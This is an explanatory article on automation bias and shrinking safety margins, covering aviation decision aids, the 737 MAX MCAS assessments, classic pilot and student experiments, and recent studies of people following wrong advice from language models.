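# Automation Bias and Shrinking Safety Margins When People Act on AI Advice Under Time Pressure

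## Automated advice, human checks and safety margins

A decision aid is a system that gives a person an assessment or a recommended action and leaves the decision to them. Decision aids range from the oil-pressure light on a car's dashboard to software that ranks the nearest airports for a crew with a sick passenger. Some use artificial intelligence (AI), and many older ones run on fixed rules. The operator is the person who has to act on the advice, change it or reject it, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller, a clinician, a baggage screener or a military commander.

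Most aids that reach service are right most of the time, and an operator who has watched one be right several hundred times has little reason to check its next output. Researchers call it automation bias when the operator then relies on the aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information, and makes errors as a result. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two usual forms: missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and following a machine instruction that is wrong. They also list time constraints among the circumstances that can make the bias worse or, in some cases, weaker, but they leave that question outside their scope.

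An organisation that relies on a person to catch a machine's mistakes loses part of that protection when the person has ten seconds for a check that needs thirty. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from aviation, because the industry automated early, airliners record flight data, and investigators publish their findings after crashes.

### Showing, recommending and carrying out

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, defines automation in the *Automation* chapter of its design standard (2003) as a device or system independently doing something that a human formerly did. This definition is broad enough to include both a radar display and an autopilot. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided automation into four stages: acquiring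 information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

For example, when a line of thunderstorms moves across a busy arrival route, weather radar collects the returns in the first stage. In the second, software works out which routes will close and when. In the third, it may propose sending six flights around the western side. If it also transmitted the new routes to the aircraft and the aircraft flew them, that would be the fourth stage. Decision aids belong to the second and third stages. Once a machine acts by itself, people have no advice left to check, and their job is to notice trouble and step in.

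A small change in design can turn a system that recommends actions into one that carries them out without approval. Parasuraman and his co-authors used a ten-step scale of automation for choosing actions. At one step, the computer suggests a single option. At the next, it carries out that option if the person approves. At the step after that, it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before going ahead. A person who is too busy, slow or unsure to respond therefore blocks the action under the second design but allows it under the third.

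A pilot who sees runway lengths, weather and fuel for eight airports has to work out where to land, while one who sees "divert to airport B" starts with an answer and, if there is time, checks whether the facts support it. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared these two kinds of support with 32 professional pilots. They used a research prototype for diversions, in which a flight cannot reach its destination and the crew must pick another airport. One version recommended up to three airports, but only once an emergency occurred. Another made no recommendations and instead marked possible limitations at the surrounding airports, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red throughout normal flight. A third version combined the two, and a baseline version had no AI.

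The researchers expected the continuous hints to reduce overreliance but slow decisions. They report that pilots with continuous support thought further beyond the limits of the system, and decided faster when the hints came together with recommendations. A pilot who has been following the state of the nearby airports for an hour already has most of the information needed to check a recommendation when it appears. An information display is still not neutral, because somebody chose which limitations turn yellow, and a problem outside that list stays uncoloured.

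### Aids that pilots and controllers use

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and issues an instruction to climb or descend when one comes too close. A terrain warning system sounds an alert when the ground is near and the aircraft is not set up to land. A flight director displays bars that show the pilot where to point the nose. In each case the pilot carries out the advice, but on some newer Airbus types the autopilot can also fly the TCAS manoeuvre, so the same advice can belong to the third stage in one cockpit and the fourth in another.

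Air traffic controllers have conflict alerts, which flash when the projected paths of two aircraft come too close, and similar warnings for low altitude. They also have planning tools, which are used further ahead of any danger. NASA's Ames Research Center developed one of these, the Traffic Management Advisor, as a decision-support tool for planning the flow of arrivals into busy terminal areas, and the FAA put it into service well before the present wave of AI. The motives for such tools haven't changed much. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) said the pressure to automate came from the need for safety and efficiency, the availability of the technology and a wish to support the controller.

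The AI aid with the widest reach in American air traffic control at the end of 2026 is one of these planning tools, SMART. According to the FAA's one-page summary, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, it uses AI to analyse airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints, predicts traffic flows and possible conflicts before flights depart, and updates its planning recommendations through the day. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that SMART draws on 200 data streams, including controller staffing, and that the contract with its maker, Air Space Intelligence, is worth nearly $876 million over 12 years.

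SMART went live on 21 September 2026 in limited form, for three airports around Washington. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy spoke that day of a slow rollout. Less than eight weeks later, on 12 November, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that SMART covered all 22 en route centers, the facilities that handle aircraft between airports, despite earlier concerns in Congress about testing and oversight.

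SMART advises traffic managers, who decide how many aircraft go where and when, rather than the controllers who keep individual aircraft apart. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the company that makes SMART, insists that the machine never makes a decision and that the human operator is "the judge". FedScoop reports that FAA staff and local facility leaders are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it. The system's stated purpose is to reduce delays and cancellations, with no claim to improve safety.

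Don Beyer, a congressman whose Virginia district includes one of the three airports, objected to the FAA trying an unproven system on his constituents. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union had no part in designing, testing or implementing the system and declined to judge its effect on members. The FAA is also short thousands of certified controllers, and many of its current controllers work mandatory overtime.

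The design has some merit, because a manager who reads a suggestion about this afternoon's arrivals usually has minutes or hours to question it, and a controller can still intervene before a poor plan leads to a collision. But "a human decides" describes only who has authority, not how often managers reject suggestions or how often they are right when they do. Those two figures would do more to settle the argument than either Buckendorf's assurances or Beyer's alarm.

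KUNR reports that airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, already use a similar product from the same company, Flyways AI, at Alaska Airlines and other carriers. The FAA's national Command Center is due to get another tool, FMDS, which the FAA describes as software that estimates current and coming traffic flows from flight plans, schedules and live positions, so that managers can adjust flights to relieve congestion. The diversion assistant that Zhang and colleagues tested is a research prototype, and no airline crew depends on it. The AI aids in service therefore advise people on the ground who have some time to think, while the aids that give a pilot seconds to respond, such as TCAS, mostly follow rules that engineers wrote in advance.

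### What a safety margin is

A safety margin is the distance between how people are running a system and the point where harm occurs. The margin can be space, time, fuel, performance or the number of independent checks remaining.

The separation between aircraft is the most familiar safety margin. Over most of the United States, controllers keep airliners at cruising altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close 16 nautical miles every minute, so they would close a 5-nautical-mile gap in just under 19 seconds.

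Jets carry reserve fuel as a safety margin. International rules require a jet to land with at least 30 minutes of flying time left, and a crew that expects to land with less must declare an emergency. The reserve allows for delays and runway closures that nobody forecast.

A third margin is the height by which many airlines require an aircraft on approach to be on the right path, at the right speed and set up for landing, which is 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. A crew that doesn't meet these conditions in time must climb away and try again. At a typical descent of 700 feet a minute, a crew has about 86 seconds from 1,000 feet, or 43 seconds from 500 feet, to notice and correct a problem before reaching the runway.

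Each of these margins can shrink without any visible effect. A flight that lands with 22 minutes of fuel instead of 30 still lands safely, and the shortfall becomes apparent only when a flight needs the missing eight minutes.

All of these examples turn into time sooner or later, so it helps to define the time margin separately. It is the time available minus the time the operator needs to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act:

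time margin = time available − (detect + diagnose + decide + act)

Suppose a crew has 40 seconds before a fault becomes unrecoverable. They need 5 seconds to notice it, 15 to work out what it is, 5 to choose a response and 5 to carry it out. That takes 30 seconds in total, which leaves a margin of 10. If the fault is confusing and diagnosis takes 30 seconds instead of 15, the margin is minus 5 seconds, and the crew is too late even if they do everything correctly.

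Suppose the same crew now has a decision aid that names the fault. Reading its message takes 3 seconds instead of the 15 for diagnosis, so the total falls to 18 seconds and the margin grows to 22. If the crew also verifies the message against evidence that doesn't come from the aid, and this takes as long as their own diagnosis would have, the total is 33 seconds, 3 more than with no aid. In this example, the aid saves time only if the crew doesn't check fully. Real checks are often quicker than a diagnosis from scratch, because confirming one suspected fault is easier than finding it among ten, so an aid can save time and still leave enough for a decent check. How much time it leaves depends on how quickly the operator can get independent evidence.

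On this account, people are under time pressure when the time available is close to or less than what a proper check needs. Depending on the check, four minutes can be a rush and eight seconds can be ample.

The designers of some aids have made this calculation and deliberately removed the human check. TCAS issues its order to climb or descend roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and the design assumes that the pilot starts to respond within about 5 seconds. Pilots train to follow the order at once, even if a controller has just told them the opposite, because checking it carefully would use up the time needed to avoid a collision.

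### How a human check counts as margin

Where there is time for a check, its value can be put into a short formula. Let *e* be the share of the aid's advice that is wrong. Let *m* be the share of that wrong advice which the operator accepts, and *v* the share of right advice which the operator wrongly overrides. The error rate of person and machine together is then

team error = e·m + (1 − e)·v

The first term counts machine errors that the person misses, and the second counts errors that the person adds by rejecting good advice. An aid working alone has an error rate of *e*, so by this measure the check is worth having whenever the team's error rate is lower than *e*.

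Here is a hypothetical example with an aid that is wrong 5% of the time. A careful checker accepts 20% of the wrong advice and overrides 2% of the right advice. A hurried checker waves through 60% of the wrong advice and, because she questions less of everything, overrides only 1% of the right advice. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, 50 of them wrong, the results are:

| Hypothetical case, e = 5% | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice overridden | Total errors | Error rate |
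|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5% |
| Careful checker (m = 20%, v = 2%) | 10 | 19 | 29 | 2.9% |
| Hurried checker (m = 60%, v = 1%) | 30 | 9.5 | 39.5 | 3.95% |

The hurried team still makes fewer errors than the aid alone. A manager who looked only at total errors would see them rise from 2.9% to 3.95%, which is unwelcome but not alarming. However, the number of machine errors that get past the human check has tripled, from 10 to 30. A drop in needless overrides offsets about half of that increase in the total.

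The same formula also shows that checking can add errors. A better aid, one that is wrong 1% of the time, makes 10 errors in 1,000 on its own. If the same two people check it, the total rises to about 16 with the hurried checker and about 22 with the careful one, because the careful checker now has 990 pieces of good advice to wrongly reject and only 10 bad ones to catch. For both checkers, checking adds more errors than it removes when the aid is wrong less than about 2.4% of the time. Counting errors alone, the organisation would then do best to use the aid without a checker.

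However, the number of errors alone is rarely the right measure. If overriding good advice makes a flight ten minutes late and accepting bad advice puts two aircraft on one runway, the columns of the table shouldn't carry equal weight. In the example with the 1% aid, the careful checker does better again once an accepted machine error is more than about two and a half times as bad as a needless override. In most safety-critical work, it is far worse than that. But the override can also be the dangerous error, as when a pilot hesitates over a correct TCAS order.

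The formula assumes that an operator who rejects wrong advice then does the right thing, but in practice she may swap one mistake for another. It also treats *m* as a fixed property of the person, although an implausible error is far easier to catch than a plausible one. Anything that makes the machine fail may also make its failure harder to see, which matters a great deal to engineers who treat the human check as one more layer of protection. If they assume that the operator misses 20% of the machine's errors and the true figure under pressure is 60%, three times as many errors will get through as they planned for, and nothing in the hardware will reveal the discrepancy.

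### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of such a mistake involved a control function rather than advice, but it is relevant because the manufacturer's safety assessment counted a prompt human response as part of the safety margin.

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted when either one of two sensors reported too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java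 Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, killing 157.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing assessed the risk of MCAS acting when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls, without exceptional skill or strength or a special procedure. It also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the control column, and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which ends with cutting off the motor and trimming by hand. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them across all its models. The guidance that the NTSB quotes does not define "immediate" in seconds, and it treats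 the period of heavy control forces as too short to count.

Because Boeing assumed a timely response, it rated the hazard "major". This class covers reduced control capability or a heavier workload for the crew, and ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the requirements on equipment, procedures and training must be.

Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator. It made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it and watched how they responded. It did not simulate the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS, because it reasoned that the test concerned the pilots' response to the movement, whatever the cause. The pilots therefore faced a turning trim wheel, a heavier control column and a dropping nose, with no other faults in the aircraft.

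The accident crews had much more to deal with. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right on the Lion Air flight, and about 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight. That single fault set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's, which triggered alerts for both. All this began around take-off, and MCAS started to push the nose down only after the crew retracted the flaps.

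On the Lion Air flight, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few inputs. The Ethiopian captain began to trim against the first input about 12 seconds after it started and 3 seconds after it ended, and corrected only part of it. After the second input, the crew discussed the cutoff switches and, according to the flight data, used them. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data indicate that the trim motor had power again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

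The NTSB found that crews responded differently on the two flights that crashed and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions. On that previous flight, a different crew met the same fault, eventually cut off the motor and flew on to a safe landing, so the response Boeing counted on was possible. But they went through several inputs before they recognised the pattern, and their captain switched the motor back on once to see whether the problem would return. Three flights, two of which were studied because they crashed, cannot give a rate at which pilots in general would fail, but they are enough to show that Boeing was wrong to assume trained crews would respond immediately with several alarms going at once.

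Boeing's assessment allowed almost no time for detection and diagnosis, but diagnosis took the crews the most time, because they had to find one cause among many symptoms while keeping the aircraft in the air. The two layers of protection, the equipment and the crew, did not fail independently. The faulty sensor created the hazard and also made it harder to recognise, by setting off the stick shaker and making the instruments disagree. Multiplying the probability of a fault by the usual probability of a slow pilot response therefore underestimates the risk, because pilots respond more slowly when the fault occurs.

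The NTSB blamed the method more than the crews. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, described a gap between the assumptions behind the certification and what the crews experienced. The board's seven recommendations to the FAA included requiring Boeing and the makers of all other airliners certified in the United States to consider every alert that could accompany a failure wherever they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. The recommendations also included cockpit systems that show pilots more clearly which action to take first.

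In another of the seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop sound methods for testing such assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely operators were to err with a particular design. In 2019 the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed, but was concerned that certification still did not require manufacturers to use them.

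## Automation bias: missed problems and wrong advice followed

The 737 MAX crews had to make sense of several alarms at once, but operators can also go wrong when an aid gives one clear answer, or no warning, and they look no further. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, American psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center on automated cockpits, introduced the term automation bias for this in the 1990s. *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes the automated cues in such cases as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut.

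Automation bias takes two forms, omission errors and commission errors. A pilot makes an omission error when a monitoring computer fails to announce falling oil pressure and she doesn't look at the oil gauge. She makes a commission error when the computer announces a loss of pressure that isn't real and she shuts down a healthy engine, even though the gauge in front of her shows normal pressure.

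An experiment can demonstrate automation bias only if the aid is sometimes wrong and the operator has access to a second source that is right. If a pilot's only oil gauge is faulty, she has nothing to check it against, so her mistake is not evidence of bias.

### Airline pilots and a false engine fire

The 1998 experiment tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. They flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Some automated functions failed without announcement, and the pilots missed about 55% of these failures.

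The researchers also programmed the crew alerting system to announce a false engine fire. According to Aviation Today, they had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

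The pilots acted first and left investigating for later, a policy they rejected when they had time to think about it. That policy might be sensible, because a large aircraft can fly on with one engine off, while a real fire that the crew ignores could destroy it. But the pilots knew the right standard and did not apply it in flight, which suggests that teaching it again would achieve little.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to misremember seeing expected cues that had never appeared when describing how they had reached their decisions. An accident investigator therefore can't rely on a pilot's honest statement that he confirmed a warning before acting on it. The same goes for an organisation that asks its staff whether they check the machine's advice.

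Every pilot in the fire experiment got the automated message, so the experiment can't show how much of their behaviour was due to automation. In a separate study mentioned by Aviation Today, 75% of crews with automatic fault-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

### Students with and without an aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flying task and provided half of them with an automated monitoring aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the set-up in detail.

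Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds in the red if the student didn't respond. There were 100 of these events over eight trials, each lasting a little more than eight minutes. The aided group received messages that announced most events and recommended a response. The aid gave no message for six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers told this group that the aid was not completely reliable and that all the other instruments were 100% accurate.

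The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for the unaided students. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one of them avoided all six errors, and 23% made all six. The share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, *m* in the earlier formula for team error, was therefore about 0.65 in this experiment, even though the same screen showed infallible instruments.

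However, the aided students did better overall. The report's averages give this breakdown of correct responses per student:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the events where it worked, and about 6 fewer where it failed, so they scored higher across all 100 events. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

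If the students had kept responding at the same rates regardless of the aid's reliability, the aid would no longer have been a net benefit once it failed on about 20% of events. That threshold assumes every event matters equally, and it would be lower if the aid failed mainly on the serious ones.

The students followed wrong instructions even though they underrated the aid's accuracy. On average, they estimated that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (−0.44), though this may only mean that students who caught more of the errors knew how many there were.

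### Unchecked or discounted evidence

A student who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge, or she may have looked and trusted the computer over it. A reminder to look could help only in the first case.

To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. The scenario stated how reliable each source was, and the students chose which engine to turn off. Across 18 versions of the scenario, they had no overall preference for the computer. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, and when the two were equal, they split about evenly. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from failing to check, not from discounting evidence people have seen.

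That conclusion goes somewhat further than the scenario supports. The students were deciding about an imaginary engine, with both readings and both reliabilities printed in front of them, no target to track and no time limit. Some consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges, so the average of zero hides individual preferences. Later laboratory work found that commission errors can arise in three ways: people check incompletely, they see the contradiction and discount it, or they look at the contrary reading without taking it in. The third would be especially hard to detect, because an eye tracker would still record the operator looking at the reading.

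### Crews, training and accountability

Skitka's group tested whether a second crew member makes it more likely that somebody notices a contradiction. In their study, 144 students completed four flights of the same simulated task, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, a "pilot" flew and pressed the buttons, while a "co-pilot" helped to monitor and did two-digit multiplications that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

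The pairs did no better than the people working alone. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in the published version of the study. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. A companion experiment at NASA also found the bias in two-person crews of pilots, although it had no solo pilots for comparison. So two crew members are not necessarily two independent checks, particularly if both rely on the same screen.

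The experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. Participants who were told they could check the aid against the instruments followed its wrong advice an average of 3.84 times out of six. Those who were told they must check it followed the wrong advice 3.31 times, which was not significantly less often. A third group was told the same and was also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. This group followed the wrong advice 2.59 times, significantly less often than either of the other groups. But that was still 43% of the wrong advice, and the explanation did not reduce omission errors.

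A display that added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference to either error. The word appeared with right and wrong instructions alike, so it gave no information about when to check. Training affected the two errors differently, perhaps because a wrong instruction can remind a trained person to be suspicious, whereas nothing prompts her before an omission error. To avoid one, she has to keep scanning the instruments for a problem that usually isn't there.

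Evidence on whether accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) linked a sense of accountability to less bias in two groups of participants. In the 1998 simulator study, however, the accountability demands that researchers imposed on pilots had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a post hoc analysis. Careful pilots may also be more likely both to check and to describe themselves as accountable.

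Imposed accountability worked better in a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Holding people accountable for accuracy reduced both overreliance and commission errors, according to Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Professional pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator for their decisions, so an experimenter's demand may add little, though nobody has shown that this explains the difference. These studies only weakly support a manager's expectation that requiring a signature on a form will produce a careful check.

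### How researchers measure the bias

Comparison with an unaided group shows that a bias exists, but not who changed which answer. Many medical studies therefore record each person's judgement before and after they see the advice. They then count "negative consultations", the cases in which a judgement changes from right to wrong after wrong advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. In 38 of the 560 pairs of estimates (about 7%), the expert was correct alone but wrong after inaccurate AI advice. Other medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. AI support still improved the experts' performance overall.

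The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was already wrong, neither of which could produce this error. The choice of denominator can make a large difference. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI aid for pathologists, the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Twelve readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, which is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. A hospital can use the 0.2% to estimate its total number of errors. The 10% is a better guide to how well its pathologists protect patients when the model is wrong, though it includes readings they might have got wrong without the aid.

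Part of the 7% may also be ordinary inconsistency, since a pathologist who looks at the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes change her estimate without any advice. A comparison group that judged the images twice without AI would show how much.

For numerical estimates, researchers also use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance to it:

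weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30% tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 50%, and she settles on 42%. The weight she gives the advice is (42 − 30) / (50 − 30), or 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward the advice on average, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI where the average was about 54%. If advice is honest and independent of one's own estimate, moving halfway is generally reasonable.

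The weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced a person's answer, whether the advice was good or bad. If the true figure in the example is 45%, the pathologist reduced her error from 15 percentage points to 3. If it is 28%, she increased her error from 2 points to 14. The weight is 0.6 in both cases, but only the second could be automation bias.

The formula also fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. When the two are close, small changes can produce extreme weights. For example, a first estimate of 30, advice of 32 and a final answer of 36 give a weight of 3. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Researchers often trim all weights to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide strong reactions in either direction. Another version of the formula divides the size of the person's change by the sum of that change and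 the remaining distance to the advice. It always gives a value from 0 to 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. If the pathologist in the example had moved from 30% down to 18%, away from the AI's 50%, it would give 0.27, as if she had taken some of the advice.

### Anchoring, mode confusion, lost skill and distrust

Some other problems with automation look similar to automation bias but call for different remedies. The closest is anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls their later estimate towards it. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a number from a rigged wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates of how many United Nations members were African countries. Nobody thought the wheel gave information about Africa, so this was not reliance on an aid. Anchoring can also affect someone who does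 look at the independent evidence. For example, a pathologist may study the slide carefully but start from the AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. They treat anchoring as closely linked to automation bias, and the two are hard to tell apart when the advice is numerical.

Mode confusion means that the operator is wrong about what the automation is doing. Before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, the crew probably entered a figure they meant as a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which the same figure meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The automation carried out an instruction that the crew had misunderstood, without giving them any bad advice.

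Loss of skill becomes visible when people work without the aid. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, describes a study of doctors who had used AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. Their detection rate without the AI dropped from 28% to 22%. Automation bias can't account for the drop, since they had no AI advice to follow, but a doctor who has lost some skill will also be worse at spotting the AI's mistakes when using it again.

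People can also underuse a good aid. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnosis compared with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. The physicians given the model may have distrusted it too much, or they may have asked it poor questions. In either case, a warning against automation bias would not have helped them and could have made things worse.

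### Advice from language models

A language model can produce a confident explanation for almost any answer, whereas an engine-fire message is a few words on a screen. Marcoccia and colleagues studied how such answers affect people's willingness to admit ignorance. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

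In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In the replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, they were 35% and 1%. Across the conditions with no money at stake, participants without AI answered correctly 27.5% of the time and those with AI 9.2%, so some people must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have worked out, for a wrong one. Where the researchers measured confidence, it rose with AI from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

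The last three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These participants gave more correct answers when AI was available, 14% to 17% instead of 7% to 11%. They also asked for advice less often in the two experiments that recorded requests. But they still declined to answer only 2% to 8% of the questions, compared with 21% to 41% among people who had the same incentive and no AI.

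Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was almost always wrong, the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That holds for the results, but the participants may still have reasoned sensibly. Under the payment rule, anyone who thinks an answer is more likely right than wrong gains by giving it, and people used to good answers from AI could reasonably expect that. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on most of these questions, although all the stronger models the researchers tried failed on the hardest one. The experiments show how people behave when the AI is wrong and nothing on the screen indicates it. Whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the advice is usually right remains untested.

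These participants had only their own memories as contrary evidence, unless they looked elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. A trial with physicians comes closer to the original definition. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The trial recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. Half got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's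 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians with the error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. These scores cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained planted errors in only three. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about twice as large, around 28 points for diagnostic reasoning.

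The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, which makes its result harder to interpret than that of the 1999 experiment with students. Good advice may have raised one group's score while bad advice lowered the other's, so the 14-point difference may combine both effects. Physicians with AI training did not reliably correct faulty advice in the trial, but it is unclear how many of them would have been right working alone.

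A follow-up trial suggests that more specific warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Some of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light calculated from three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, though the uncertainty range ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light varied from case to case, unlike the word "Verify" on the students' screens, so it could direct attention to the doubtful cases.

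Experience also offers some protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review also calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

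As in the cockpit, the advice in these tasks arrives as one definite answer, and a wrong answer looks much like a right one. The physicians and radiologists could also check it against their own evidence, as the pilots could with their five fire indicators. But pilots have to keep flying while they check, whereas the physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, and the patients in the written cases did not get worse while they thought. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than a consultation as it unfolds.

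The planted errors were also far more frequent than an airline would tolerate from a certified warning system. Half of the cases in the flawed-advice group contained one, so those physicians had many chances to become suspicious, whereas a pilot may go years without seeing a false fire message. A participant who doubts the AI's answer to a film question can also decline to answer and move on, but a crew that doubts a fire warning still has to decide whether to keep the engine running.

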